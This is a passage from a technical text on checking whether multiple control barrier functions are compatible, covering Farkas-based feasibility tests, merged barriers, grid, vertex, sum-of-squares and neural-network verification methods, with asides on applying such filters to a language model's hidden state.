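This is the amount by which condition $k$ holds when the input is zero, and it is negative if the condition fails there. The condition itself becomes $r_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge 0$. Molnar and Ames prove that, with unlimited inputs, the QP has a solution at $x$ if and only if, for all weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_g b_k(x) = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k r_k(x) \ge 0.$$

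Whenever a non-negative combination of the conditions cancels the input's effect, the remaining terms must sum to at least zero. With a single barrier, this means $r(x)$ must be at least zero wherever $L_g b(x)$ is zero, which is the usual test for a CBF.

One direction of the proof takes a single step. Suppose that $u$ satisfies every condition. Multiplying condition $k$ by $\lambda_k$ and adding them up gives

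$$\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x) + \Big(\sum_k \lambda_k L_g b_k(x)\Big) u \ge 0.$$

If the bracket is zero, the first sum must be non-negative.

The other direction uses Farkas's lemma, by which a finite system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a non-negative combination that is a false statement without variables, such as $0 \ge 1$. The previous section used the same idea to prove that a polytope of states is empty. Here the variables are the inputs. If the QP had no solution, there would be weights for which the input cancels and $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x)$ is negative. The theorem's condition rules out such weights, so the QP has a solution.

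The lemma follows by eliminating one input component at a time. With one component, each condition gives a lower bound on $u$, gives an upper bound, or does not involve $u$. A common $u$ exists if no lower bound exceeds an upper bound and the conditions without $u$ hold. Adding positive multiples of a lower-bound condition and an upper-bound condition so that $u$ cancels gives the inequality that compares their bounds. With more components, the same step removes them one at a time, and the inequalities left at the end are combinations of the original ones. If they all hold, working backwards gives a value for each component.

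Molnar and Ames use a Lagrangian dual instead. Their proof replaces "one input works for all weights" with "for every choice of weights, some input works". By Farkas's lemma, these statements are equivalent for finitely many linear inequalities, though not in general.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) states the theorem for any set of linear inequalities in $u$, so the same test also covers linear input limits. For example, the limit $u_1 \ge -1$ adds an inequality with row $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and remainder 1.

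The vector $L_g b_k(x)$ is perpendicular to the boundary of the half-space of inputs that condition $k$ allows, and it points into that half-space. If no combination of these vectors cancels, apart from the one with all weights zero, the half-spaces always overlap, though perhaps only at very large inputs. If some combination does cancel, as with two vectors in opposite directions or three vectors 120 degrees apart, the half-spaces may not overlap, and the sign of the remainder shows whether they do.

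To test a recorded state, the designer can solve a linear program:

$$\max_{u \in U,\ \rho}\ \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge \rho, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The constraints are compatible if the largest $\rho$ is at least zero. A positive value is the margin left for errors. If the value is negative, the solver's multipliers give the weights $\lambda_k$, which identify the conflicting constraints. This test covers one state at a time, and the next section covers all states at once.

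### Two constraints, and what an error margin does to them

Two conditions with non-zero rows can conflict only if the rows point in exactly opposite directions. For this case, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, derive an explicit test that amounts to

$$\frac{r_1(x)}{\|L_g b_1(x)\|} + \frac{r_2(x)}{\|L_g b_2(x)\|} \ge 0.$$

Each term is the signed distance from the zero input to the edge of a half-space. The sum is the width of the strip between the two edges, so the test requires a nonnegative width.

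One example is a car that follows a slower one and responds to its controls with a delay. The controller chooses how fast the acceleration command changes, which turns the acceleration limit into a second barrier. With one input, "opposite directions" means opposite signs. The signs are opposite during braking, when the distance rule may require harder braking than the acceleration limit allows.

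Kiss and colleagues say that including the braking distance in the barrier shrinks the region where the pair of constraints needs checking. This appears to rest on a sign error. Their sign implies that speeding up would make the following car safer at the start of their simulation, when it is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a car doing 14. Differentiating their barrier gives a row that stays negative whenever the following car is closing in, so the designer must check the pair throughout the braking phase. Both constraints held in their simulation, but it only tested the states the car visited.

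Their robustness result matters for learned barriers. Adding a safety margin lowers $r_k$. With unlimited inputs, a single barrier's constraint can still be met, because the kind of margin they use is zero wherever the row is zero. But two compatible barriers may stop being compatible once each has a margin.

This can easily happen in the corridor with $x' = u$, width 1 and $\alpha = 1$. The two wall constraints allow inputs from $-x$ to $1 - x$, an interval of length 1. To cover a value error $e$ and a gradient error $e_g$ at speeds up to $M$, each constraint needs the margin $\alpha e + e_g M$ derived earlier. With $e = 0.05$, $e_g = 0.5$ and $M = 1$, each margin removes 0.55 from one end of the interval, so the filter has no input to return at any position in the corridor.

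### Shortcuts

If the input is unlimited, linearly independent rows $L_g b_k(x)$ suffice. Independence means that only zero weights cancel the input, which leaves a remainder of zero. It also means that some input gives every barrier exactly the rate of change the designer asks for. Independence requires at least as many input components as barriers. Fourteen barriers on a hidden state with thousands of components can easily meet this requirement, but a robot with two input components and three pillars to avoid cannot.

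If two rows are independent but nearly opposite, an input can satisfy both conditions, but it has to be very large. Suppose the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.01)$, and each barrier has to rise by 1 per second. The first condition gives $u_1 \ge 1$, and the second then requires $u_2 \ge 200$. An input that large may be physically impossible. In a language model, it would move the hidden state far beyond the region where the barrier's gradient is reliable.

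*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a related sufficient condition. It requires a vector built from the constraints to lie in the image of a matrix, which keeps the QP's dual problem bounded.

Cohen and colleagues study upper and lower limits on several outputs, with as many outputs as inputs. This gives $2m$ conditions on $m$ input components, so the rows cannot all be independent. But they come in opposite pairs, one for each output, and the rows of different outputs are independent. The input therefore cancels only if both weights in each pair are equal. For outputs that respond directly to the input, the remainder is

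$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \alpha\, (\text{upper limit}_i - \text{lower limit}_i),$$

which is never negative. A similar formula holds if the input first appears in a higher derivative.

The example is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its inputs are thrust and turning moment, and its constraints limit height and tilt. The constraints are compatible as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees, because at 90 degrees thrust no longer affects height. The result does not account for input limits, and close to 90 degrees even a small height correction needs a very large thrust.

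Constraints that act through separate inputs also need no joint test. Breeden and Panagou describe this separation as a common assumption when designers use several CBFs. If each barrier depends on its own input components, and the limits on those components are also separate, the designer can choose each part of the input independently.

Helly's theorem still applies when input limits rule out the independence argument. By this theorem, a finite collection of convex sets in $m$ dimensions has a common point if every $m + 1$ of them have one. The allowed inputs that satisfy one barrier's condition form a convex set if $U$ is convex. With $m$ input components, it is therefore enough to check that every group of $m + 1$ barriers has an allowed input in common. This means checking pairs of barriers for a car with only a throttle and triples for a robot with two input components.

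Pairs are not enough for the robot. Consider the conditions

$$u_1 \ge 0, \qquad u_2 \ge 0, \qquad u_1 + u_2 \le -1.$$

Any two of the constraints have a common solution, but all three together do not. Adding the three with all weights equal to 1 cancels the input and leaves $-1$.

With fourteen barriers and two input components, there are 364 triples of barriers to test, so solving the linear program is simpler at a single state. Helly's theorem is more useful for finding the cause of a conflict, because every conflict occurs within some group of at most $m + 1$ barriers. It doesn't reduce the work for a hidden state with thousands of components, since $m + 1$ is then larger than the number of barriers, $K$.

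### Two walls and a limited acceleration

The point mass heading into a corner, described in the first section, shows what input limits can do. Breeden and Panagou give it position $q$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $u$, with each component of $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. Two slanted walls meet at the origin. With their slope parameter $\gamma$ equal to 1, and with signs changed so that positive means safe, the constraint functions are

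$$s_1 = -q_1 - q_2, \qquad s_2 = -q_1 + q_2.$$

The acceleration can raise $s_1'$ at a rate of at most 2, by taking $u = (-1, -1)$, and $s_2'$ at the same rate with $u = (-1, 1)$. A mass approaching wall $i$ can therefore stop in time if its approach speed $-s_i'$ is at most $2\sqrt{s_i}$. This gives the barriers

$$b_i = 2\sqrt{s_i} + s_i', \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

Now put the mass at $q = (-1/4, 0)$ with velocity $v = (1, 0)$.

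- Both constraint functions equal $1/4$, and both fall at a rate of 1.
- Both barriers equal $2 \cdot 1/2 - 1 = 0$, so the state is on the edge of both safe sets.
- Each barrier changes at the rate $b_i' = s_i'' + s_i'/\sqrt{s_i} = s_i'' - 2$. Because $b_i = 0$, this rate must be at least zero, whatever the value of $\alpha$.
- The two conditions are $-u_1 - u_2 \ge 2$ and $-u_1 + u_2 \ge 2$.

The input $(-1, -1)$ meets the first condition, and $(-1, 1)$ meets the second. Under the first input, $s_1(t) = (t - 1/2)^2$, so the mass stops just as it touches the first wall. But no input meets both conditions, because adding them gives $-2u_1 \ge 4$, or $u_1 \le -2$, and $u_1$ cannot go below $-1$. The best input for both barriers together is $(-1, 0)$, under which each falls at a rate of 1.

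Applying the theorem reveals this conflict once the input limit is included. The limit $u_1 \ge -1$ has row $(1, 0)$ and remainder 1. The two walls have rows $(-1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, each with remainder $-2$. With a weight of 1 on each wall and 2 on the limit, the input cancels and the total remainder is $-2 - 2 + 2 = -2$.

The two walls' rows are perpendicular, so the two conditions don't conflict with each other. Without the input limit, $(-2, 0)$ would satisfy both. With the limit, no input does, because avoiding the corner requires twice the acceleration available in that direction.

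No other filter could keep the mass from crossing a wall either. Even at full braking, the mass needs a distance of $1^2/(2 \cdot 1) = 0.5$ to stop its forward motion, and the corner is 0.25 away, so it crosses a wall within 0.29 seconds, whatever it does sideways. The constraints also conflict at nearby states. The same weights work everywhere because the rows are constant, and the remainder varies continuously, so it is negative at those states too. A later section on changing constraints shows how to repair this example.

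### What compatibility guarantees

If a controller satisfies all the conditions along a trajectory, the comparison argument from the first section applies to each barrier separately:

$$b_k(t) \ge b_k(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A trajectory that starts in the joint safe set therefore stays in it. In terms of sets, Cohen and colleagues note that the intersection of forward invariant sets is forward invariant. As with a single barrier, the controller must also be sufficiently regular.

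Isaly and colleagues give two versions of the invariance theorem, which differ in where the conditions must hold. In the main version, the controller only has to be continuous, but it must satisfy the conditions in a neighbourhood of the boundary, including states just outside the joint safe set. The other version replaces these conditions with the boundary test, that no barrier equal to zero may decrease. It needs a Lipschitz continuous controller, similarly regular dynamics, and, at each boundary point, a direction in which every barrier equal to zero there increases.

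This last requirement matters when, for example, $b_1 = x_2$ and $b_2 = -x_2 - x_1^2$, so the joint safe set contains only the origin. If the state moves right at constant speed 1, both barriers have zero rate of change at the origin, so the boundary test passes even though the state leaves the set immediately. No direction from the origin raises both barriers at once. The main version detects the problem because it also checks the neighbourhood, including $(0.1, 0)$, where $b_2$ is negative and still falling. Two learned safe sets that barely touch can have the same problem.

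Invariance for all time also requires that solutions do not diverge to infinity in finite time. To ensure this, Isaly and colleagues assume either that the joint safe set is bounded or that velocities are bounded or grow at most linearly with the state.

They also prove a recovery result, which they believe to be the first for several CBFs. If the joint safe set is closed and bounded, and the controller makes each barrier strictly increase outside its own safe set, then the joint safe set is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough stay nearby and approach it. The usual condition $b_k' \ge -\alpha b_k$ guarantees this increase wherever $b_k$ is negative, but the constraints must also be compatible outside the joint safe set.

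### Continuity of the filtered input

The QP can have a solution at every state and still produce an input that jumps. Suppose that a number $s$ varies continuously with the state and that the two conditions are

$$u_2 \ge 0, \qquad u_2 \le s\,u_1,$$

with nominal input $(-1, 0)$. At $s = 0$, the conditions force $u_2 = 0$ and leave $u_1$ free, so the filter accepts the nominal input. For any positive $s$, however small, they require $u_1 \ge 0$, and the nearest allowed input is $(0, 0)$. The output jumps by 1 as $s$ becomes positive.

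This happens because no input satisfies both conditions strictly at $s = 0$. The continuity theorem of Isaly and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that every state has an input that satisfies all the conditions strictly. Such an input still satisfies them when the state changes slightly, so the set of allowed inputs cannot suddenly lose a large part. If the conditions are also continuous and the objective is strictly convex, the nearest allowed input is unique and varies continuously with the state. The proof does not require the set of allowed inputs to be bounded, which matters because half-spaces are unbounded.

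The designer can check strict feasibility with a stronger form of the Farkas test. Some input satisfies all the conditions strictly if and only if every combination of the conditions that has at least one positive weight and cancels the input leaves a positive remainder. The corridor passes because the remainder is $\alpha w$ when both weights are 1, where $w$ is the corridor's width.

Isaly and colleagues leave Lipschitz continuity open for the general problem and point to an earlier result for quadratic programs with at most two constraints. Cohen and colleagues prove Lipschitz continuity for upper and lower limits on outputs. No input can make the upper-limit and lower-limit conditions for the same output hold with equality at once, so the rows of the conditions that do hold with equality are always linearly independent.

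### Systems that can stand still

Under $x' = u$, condition $k$ is $\nabla b_k(x)^\top u \ge -\alpha b_k(x)$. At a jointly safe state, the right-hand side is zero or negative for every $k$, so the zero input satisfies all the conditions. This still holds under input limits that allow the zero input. *A Unified Stability Analysis* also lists systems without drift among the cases where the QP is feasible. For a language model, the zero input would keep the hidden state the same from one token to the next, which is safe in this sense but would produce little useful text.

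Conflicts can therefore arise only outside the joint safe set. Suppose a robot on a line must stay outside a pillar between $-1$ and $1$, with $b_1 = x^2 - 1$, and to the left of a wall at $0.6$, with $b_2 = 0.6 - x$. The joint safe set is $x \le -1$. If the robot is at $0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the pillar's condition is $u \ge 0.75$ and the wall's condition is $u \le 0.1$, so no input satisfies both. They conflict because the gradient of $b_1$ points towards the nearer edge of the pillar, at $x = 1$, which is beyond the wall.

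For some barriers, this cannot happen. Suppose that every $b_k$ is concave, meaning that its graph never lies above any of its tangents' values (it curves downwards or is straight), and that $z$ is a jointly safe state. Concavity gives

$$\nabla b_k(x)^\top (z - x) \ \ge\ b_k(z) - b_k(x) \ \ge\ -b_k(x).$$

The input $u = \alpha(z - x)$, which moves the state straight toward $z$, then satisfies every condition, even if $x$ is far outside the joint safe set. Linear constraints such as those of the Safety Polytope are concave, so they are compatible everywhere if the polytope is not empty and the controller can move the feature vector freely. Neural barriers are generally not concave, so the designer has to test whether they are compatible at the unsafe hidden states the filter is supposed to recover from.

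### How merging can destroy invariance

The smooth minimum always has a single condition, which removes the question of compatibility. But it can turn a set that a controller can hold for ever into one that no controller can hold. Take a state with two components, of which the input moves only one:

$$x' = u, \qquad y' = -y, \qquad b_1 = y + x, \qquad b_2 = y - x.$$

The joint safe set is $y \ge |x|$, a wedge with its tip at the origin. The input $u = -x$ makes $x$ shrink at the same relative rate as $y$, so the state never leaves the wedge. With $\alpha = 2$, the separate conditions together allow every input from $-y - 2x$ to $y - 2x$, so they are compatible wherever $y \ge 0$.

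The smooth minimum of the two barriers is

$$B = y - \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln\left(e^{\kappa x} + e^{-\kappa x}\right).$$

The logarithm is smallest at $x = 0$, where it equals $\ln 2$, so the merged set contains no state with $y$ below $\ln 2/\kappa$. But $y$ decays towards zero regardless of the input, so every trajectory leaves the merged set. If $\kappa = 10$ and the state starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the threshold is 0.0693 and the state leaves by $t = \ln(1/0.0693) \approx 2.67$. Raising $\kappa$ to 100 only delays this to about 4.97.

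When the state leaves the merged set along $x = 0$, the original rules still hold, but the controller has lost its guarantee. Even before then, with $\alpha = 2$, no input can satisfy the merged condition at $x = 0$ once $y$ drops below 0.139, at about $t = 1.98$, because the input has no effect on $B$ there. At the nearby point $x = 0.01$, $y = 0.1$, the merged condition requires $u \le -0.40$, but the separate conditions allow only inputs from $-0.12$ to $0.08$, so the merged filter must violate the condition for $b_1$.

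The size of the general gap follows from the weights $w_k$ and their entropy $S$, introduced earlier. If an input satisfies all the separate conditions, then

$$B' = \sum_k w_k b_k' \ \ge\ -\alpha \sum_k w_k b_k \ =\ -\alpha B - \frac{\alpha S}{\kappa} \ \ge\ -\alpha B - \frac{\alpha \ln K}{\kappa}.$$

An input that satisfies all the separate conditions can therefore violate the merged condition by at most $\alpha \ln K/\kappa$, which is $\alpha$ times the largest gap between $B$ and the true minimum.

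The same calculation shows that raising the merged barrier by $\ln K/\kappa$ closes the gap, because $B + \ln K/\kappa$ satisfies its own barrier condition wherever the constraints are compatible. But this shift is equivalent to dividing the sum of exponentials by $K$, which can admit states that break a rule, and without the shift, compatibility does not guarantee that $B$ is a CBF.

For OR, Molnar and Ames prove that the smooth maximum is a CBF if the Farkas condition holds with the merging weights. The proof relies on $B$ being at least as large as every $b_k$, so that $\alpha B \ge \alpha b_k$. For AND, the inequality is reversed, and their theorem and its proof in the appendix cover only the error bounds and the fact that the merged set lies inside the joint safe set. For nested rules, they say that proving $B$ is a CBF would take "additional conditions like" the Farkas condition.

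The wedge shows that the Farkas condition itself would not be enough for AND. With $\alpha = 2$, the condition holds at every state with $y > 0$, and no trajectory leaves that half-plane. But at $x = 0$, $y = \ln 2/\kappa$, the merged barrier $B$ is zero and decreasing for every input, so it is not a CBF for any decay rate.

A uniform margin is enough. Suppose that at every state in the merged set, some input satisfies $b_k' \ge -\alpha b_k + \rho$ for all $k$, with the same $\rho > 0$ everywhere. The same input then satisfies the merged condition if

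$$\kappa \ge \frac{\alpha \ln K}{\rho}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the earlier rule for keeping the smoothing error within a tolerance, here $\rho$. The linear program above computes the available $\rho$ at a given state. In the wedge with $\alpha = 2$, the largest $\rho$ is $y$, which approaches zero at the tip, so no value of $\kappa$ works. Under $x' = u$, the zero input keeps $B$ constant, so a controller can keep the state in the merged set for any $\kappa$, provided the set is not empty.

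## Proving compatibility over the whole joint safe set

For a single state $x$, the linear program in the previous section returns the largest margin $\rho(x)$ by which one allowed input can satisfy all the barrier conditions. Before deployment, the designer needs to know that this margin is nonnegative throughout the joint safe set. It should also be nonnegative just outside the set, because the main invariance theorem of Isaly and colleagues covers a neighbourhood of the boundary.

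If the dynamics are $x' = u$ and the input may be zero, the zero input satisfies all the constraints at every state in the joint safe set, so they are compatible there. For systems with drift, a proof must extend compatibility from finitely many tested states to all the states between them.

### Grid sampling

Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, limit how fast the conditions can change between samples. Suppose the linear program at $x$ returns the margin $\rho$ and the input $u^*$. Now keep this input and move to a nearby state, changing each component of $x$ by at most $d$. Suppose that every remainder $r_k$ then changes by at most $L_r d$, and that the changes in the components of every row $L_g b_k$ add up to at most $L_a d$. Condition $k$ therefore loses at most $(L_a \|u^*\|_\infty + L_r)\,d$, where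 $\|u^*\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest input component. The same input still satisfies all the conditions as long as

$$d \le \frac{\rho(x)}{L_a \|u^*\|_\infty + L_r}.$$

One linear program thus certifies a whole cube around $x$, with sides of twice this length. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cover the joint safe set with cubes and solve the linear program at the centre of each.
2. If any margin is negative, stop. The constraints are incompatible at that state.
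3. Remove every cube that lies inside the certified cube around its centre.
4. Cover what remains with smaller cubes and repeat.

If the inputs are bounded and the margin is at least some $\eta > 0$ everywhere, the cubes eventually become small enough and the algorithm stops. If the margin falls to exactly zero somewhere, the algorithm may refine the cubes forever. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum cube size. The algorithm may then stop without determining whether the constraints are compatible, but it still gives an upper bound on the margin that they can have everywhere.

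The case study has two state variables, two inputs and two barriers, which keep the state between two ellipses:

$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + u_2,$$

$$b_1 = q(x) - 1, \qquad b_2 = 2 - q(x), \qquad q(x) = 0.5x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.3x_2^2.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and inputs between $-3$ and $3$, the algorithm needed three rounds. None of the 200 squares in the first round passed. In the second round, 3,204 of 4,869 smaller squares passed, and in the third, with squares 0.0156 wide, all of them did. This took 169 seconds on a laptop. With inputs limited to between $-2$ and $2$, the algorithm took 23 seconds to find an incompatible state at $(-1.5, -1.25)$, where the best margin is $-0.36$.

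Tan and Dimarogonas use $L_r = 13$, which is too small for the rectangle on which they define it. They take the largest component of the gradient, but the argument requires the sum of the components' absolute values, which reaches 23 at one corner of the rectangle. With $L_r = 23$, $L_a = 2.4$, an input of size 3 and a margin of 0.5, the certified square is about 0.033 wide instead of 0.050.

Their conclusion that the constraints are compatible is still correct. Neither component of the drift exceeds 2.93 in size anywhere in the joint safe set, so the input $u = -f(x)$ is within the limits of $\pm 3$. This input holds the state still, which satisfies both conditions.

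The main obstacle is the number of state variables. With $n$ of them, a joint safe set 64 cubes wide in every direction contains $64^n$ cubes. In the case study, the first two rounds covered 5,069 squares in 73 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds per square. The table applies this rate to higher dimensions without accounting for the larger linear programs.

| State variables | Cubes | Time at 14 ms per cube | Share of cubes within four of the boundary |
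|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 1 minute | 23% |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 2.8 days | 41% |
| 10 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about 500 million years | 74% |

Running the linear programs in parallel and using local values of $L_a$ and $L_r$ both help, but the growth is still exponential. Tan and Dimarogonas also suggest checking only a layer near the boundary, since invariance depends on the conditions there. This saves little computation in ten dimensions, because most of a cube's volume is near its surface (last column).

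### From corners to the interior

A box with ten dimensions has only 1,024 corners. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give conditions under which tests at the corners are enough. Their region is the convex hull of $N$ states $x^1, \dots, x^N$, meaning all weighted averages of those states. They make three assumptions:

- At each corner $x^j$, some allowed input $u^j$ satisfies all $K$ conditions, and the set of allowed inputs is convex.
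- Every remainder $r_k$ is concave on the hull.
- For each input component, the entries that multiply it in the rows $L_g b_k$ are all concave, all convex or all affine (linear plus a constant). If they are concave, the component may not be negative, and if they are convex, it may not be positive.

For any fixed input that respects these signs, the left-hand side of every condition is concave in $x$, so its value at a weighted average of corners is at least the weighted average of its values at those corners.

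These assumptions are not enough if the corners need different inputs. Mousavi and colleagues give an example with $x$ between 0 and 3, $u$ between 0 and 10, and the conditions

$$10 - x - (x-4)^2 u \ge 0, \qquad u - x \ge 0.$$

The input $u = 0.5$ satisfies both conditions at $x = 0$, and $u = 3$ satisfies both at $x = 3$. At $x = 1.5$, the first condition requires $u \le 1.36$ and the second requires $u \ge 1.5$, so no input satisfies both.

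The simplest remedy is to look for one input that works at every corner. An offline linear program does this:

$$\max_{u,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_k(x^j) + L_g b_k(x^j)\,u \ge t \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j,$$

with $u$ limited to allowed values of the right signs. It has $m + 1$ unknowns for $m$ input components, and $KN$ barrier inequalities. If the optimal $t$ is at least zero, the same constant input satisfies every condition throughout the hull.

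If no common input exists, the designer can try blending. At the state $x = \sum_j \lambda_j x^j$, the controller applies $u = \sum_j \lambda_j u^j$, with the same weights. If the rows $L_g b_k$ are constant, this always works, because

$$r_k(x) + L_g b_k\,u \ \ge\ \sum_j \lambda_j \left( r_k(x^j) + L_g b_k\,u^j \right) \ \ge\ 0.$$

If the rows vary, blending also multiplies one corner's row by another corner's input. The certificate therefore needs a further condition for every barrier and every pair of corners:

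$$\left(L_g b_k(x^i) - L_g b_k(x^j)\right)(u^i - u^j) \le 0.$$

With one input, this means that a corner with a larger input must not also have a larger entry in its row. The example above violates this because the entry for the first condition rises from $-16$ to $-1$ while the input rises from 0.5 to 3. A larger linear program can search for all the corner inputs together, with the pairwise conditions as constraints. It has $Nm + 1$ unknowns and about $KN + KN(N-1)/2$ inequalities. All these tests are sufficient but not necessary, so the safety constraints may still be compatible if a test fails.

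The first case study is a house with three rooms, each with a heater valve that opens from 0 to 1. The state is the three room temperatures, and six barriers keep each one between 25 and 30 degrees. The hull is the whole joint safe set, a cube with eight corners. Mousavi and colleagues report that the linear program finds a common input of 0.78 for every valve. In simulations from ten random starting states, this constant input kept all the temperatures in range, whereas every run under the nominal controller eventually left the range.

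The setting of 0.78 leaves no margin when all three rooms are at 25 degrees. The true optimum of the linear program is 0.95, with a margin of 0.34. For a version with only the three lower limits, the paper gives a safe range of 0.72 to 1. The lower end should also be 0.78, since at 0.72 a house with every room at 25 degrees would keep cooling.

The second system needs blending. It has two state variables, one input between $-1$ and $1$, and the barriers $1 + x_1 + x_2$ and $1 - x_1 - x_2$. The input must be at most $-0.9$ at $(0, 1)$ and at least $0.9$ at $(0, -1)$, so no single input works at both points. The rows are constant, so blending the corner inputs works throughout a hexagon. The paper gives no running times.

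The joint safe set here is an unbounded strip, and the hexagon covers only part of it. The barriers keep the state in the strip but not necessarily in the hexagon, where the certificate applies. In this example, no input that satisfies both barrier conditions can take the state out of the hexagon, so the guarantee continues to hold. In general, the designer has to check that the state cannot leave the hull, or choose a hull that contains the whole joint safe set.

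### Sum-of-squares programs

Schneeberger, Dörfler and Mastellone (2023), in *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, construct barriers that are compatible from the start. Their method needs polynomial dynamics and polynomial barriers. It relies on sums of squares, such as $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$, which are never negative. A polynomial is a sum of squares if and only if it equals $z(x)^\top Q\, z(x)$, where $z(x)$ lists powers and products of the variables and $Q$ is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning $v^\top Q v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. A solver can search for $Q$ with semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming to such matrices.

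To make the barriers compatible, Schneeberger and colleagues give them all the same controller, $u = p(x)/s(x)$, where $p$ is a vector of polynomials and $s$ is a positive polynomial. With signs changed so that positive means safe, they require that

$$\nabla b_k^\top (s f + g p) + q_k b_k$$

be a sum of squares for every $k$, for some polynomial $q_k$. Dividing by $s$ gives

$$b_k' \ge -\frac{q_k}{s}\, b_k .$$

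This is the barrier condition with a decay rate that depends on the state. By the comparison argument, $b_k$ still stays non-negative if $q_k/s$ is bounded, as it is in a bounded region. Since $p$ and $s$ are the same in every condition, a single input satisfies them all.

The requirement multiplies unknown barriers by an unknown controller, so one semidefinite program cannot find both. The algorithm alternates instead:

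1. Fix the controller and the polynomials $q_k$, and search for barriers with a large joint safe set inside the allowed region.
2. Fix the barriers, and search for a controller and new $q_k$ that satisfy the conditions with more room to spare.

If the starting point is feasible, every later step is too, and the objective never gets worse, but the result may be only a local optimum. A failed search does not prove incompatibility, because compatible barriers of a higher degree may exist.

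The case study is a power converter between direct and alternating current, with three state variables and two inputs. The algorithm found two barriers of degree four, one for the current limit and one for the voltage limit, and a function that proves stability. It finished in 90 seconds, and the joint safe set closely fitted the allowed region.

The programs did not include input limits, but a designer could add them as further polynomial inequalities on $p$ and $s$.

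The matrices grow more slowly with dimension than a grid does. For a polynomial of degree six, $Q$ has 10 rows with two state variables, 35 with four and 286 with ten. For a hidden state with 4,096 components, it would have about 11 billion rows.

### When the barriers are neural networks

A trained network is generally neither concave nor polynomial, so it does not meet the assumptions of the corner or sum-of-squares methods. Grid sampling works for a smooth network, but $L_a$ and $L_r$ must bound how fast the network's gradient changes. No such bounds exist for a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, because its gradient jumps.

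A ReLU network is piecewise linear, however, so a verifier can check it piece by piece. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) checked the pieces on the boundary of the safe set and the intersections of those pieces, and *SEEV* (2024) combined exact verification with training.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intersections need no separate check for systems without a free input. The barrier has a constant gradient on each piece that the boundary passes through. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if the velocity does not point against this gradient at any boundary point of any such piece. A single violation therefore proves the barrier wrong. The number of pieces still limits the method, since a network with 128 neurons can in principle have up to $2^{128}$.

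*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* handles smooth activations and limited inputs. Its verifier divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex, it computes linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its gradient and the dynamics, and combines them into a linear lower bound on the barrier condition. If this bound is non-negative at the corners, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

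The method fully certified six benchmark barriers, taking between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes for each. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The longest run was on a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, but the method had to examine about three million regions. On two networks that a satisfiability solver could also verify, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The systems are small; one of the larger ones, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables and one input.

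These papers verify one barrier at a time. For systems with an input, the verifier checks whether *some* allowed input satisfies that barrier's condition. Both walls in Breeden and Panagou's corner example would pass this test, even though their conditions conflict near the corner.

Separate checks can still give a joint proof if they all use the same controller, as in the sum-of-squares method. The designer fixes a controller $u = \pi(x)$, substitutes it into the dynamics, and verifies each barrier for the resulting system. If every barrier passes, each safe set is forward invariant under $\pi$, and so is their intersection. To show that the QP also has a solution, the designer must verify that $\pi$ satisfies the full condition $b_k' \ge -\alpha b_k$ for every barrier at every relevant state, not just on the boundary.

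The linear bounds could also be used to check the barriers jointly without fixing a controller, though none of these papers does so. Mousavi and colleagues note that a concave lower bound can replace the remainder $r_k$, and a linear bound is concave. On each simplex, a linear program could look for one input that satisfies the bounded conditions of all $K$ barriers at the corners. It would use the lower bound on an entry of $L_g b_k$ when the matching input component is positive and the upper bound when it is negative. The number of simplices would still grow quickly with dimension, so the check would remain impractical for a hidden state with thousands of components.

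### When no proof is affordable

The designer can still solve the single-state linear program at every state the system visits in test runs. Any negative margin disproves compatibility. If every margin is non-negative, the result supports only a statistical claim, which depends on how the designer counts.

Successive states in a run are similar, so 10,000 states from ten runs provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent samples. It is safer to count each run as one sample, and as a failure if any of its states has a negative margin. If $N$ independent runs produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the share of runs that would fail is below

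$$1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With 3,000 runs, this is 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the limit is about 0.16%.

Counting runs also measures how often a run meets an incompatible state, which is what matters in use. Even if a test on independently drawn states shows that fewer than 0.03% are incompatible, up to 15% of 500-step runs could still meet one.

As with the conformal thresholds, the claim covers only runs from the same source as the test runs, with the same filter settings. If the designer changes a barrier or the decay rate after seeing a failure, the new version must be tested on fresh runs. The claim does not cover runs in which a user searches for prompts that make the constraints conflict.

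The designer can look for such cases by searching near the visited states with the smallest margins for states with even smaller margins. This can find a conflict that random runs would miss, but an unsuccessful search does not lower the statistical limit.

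## Changing constraints that conflict

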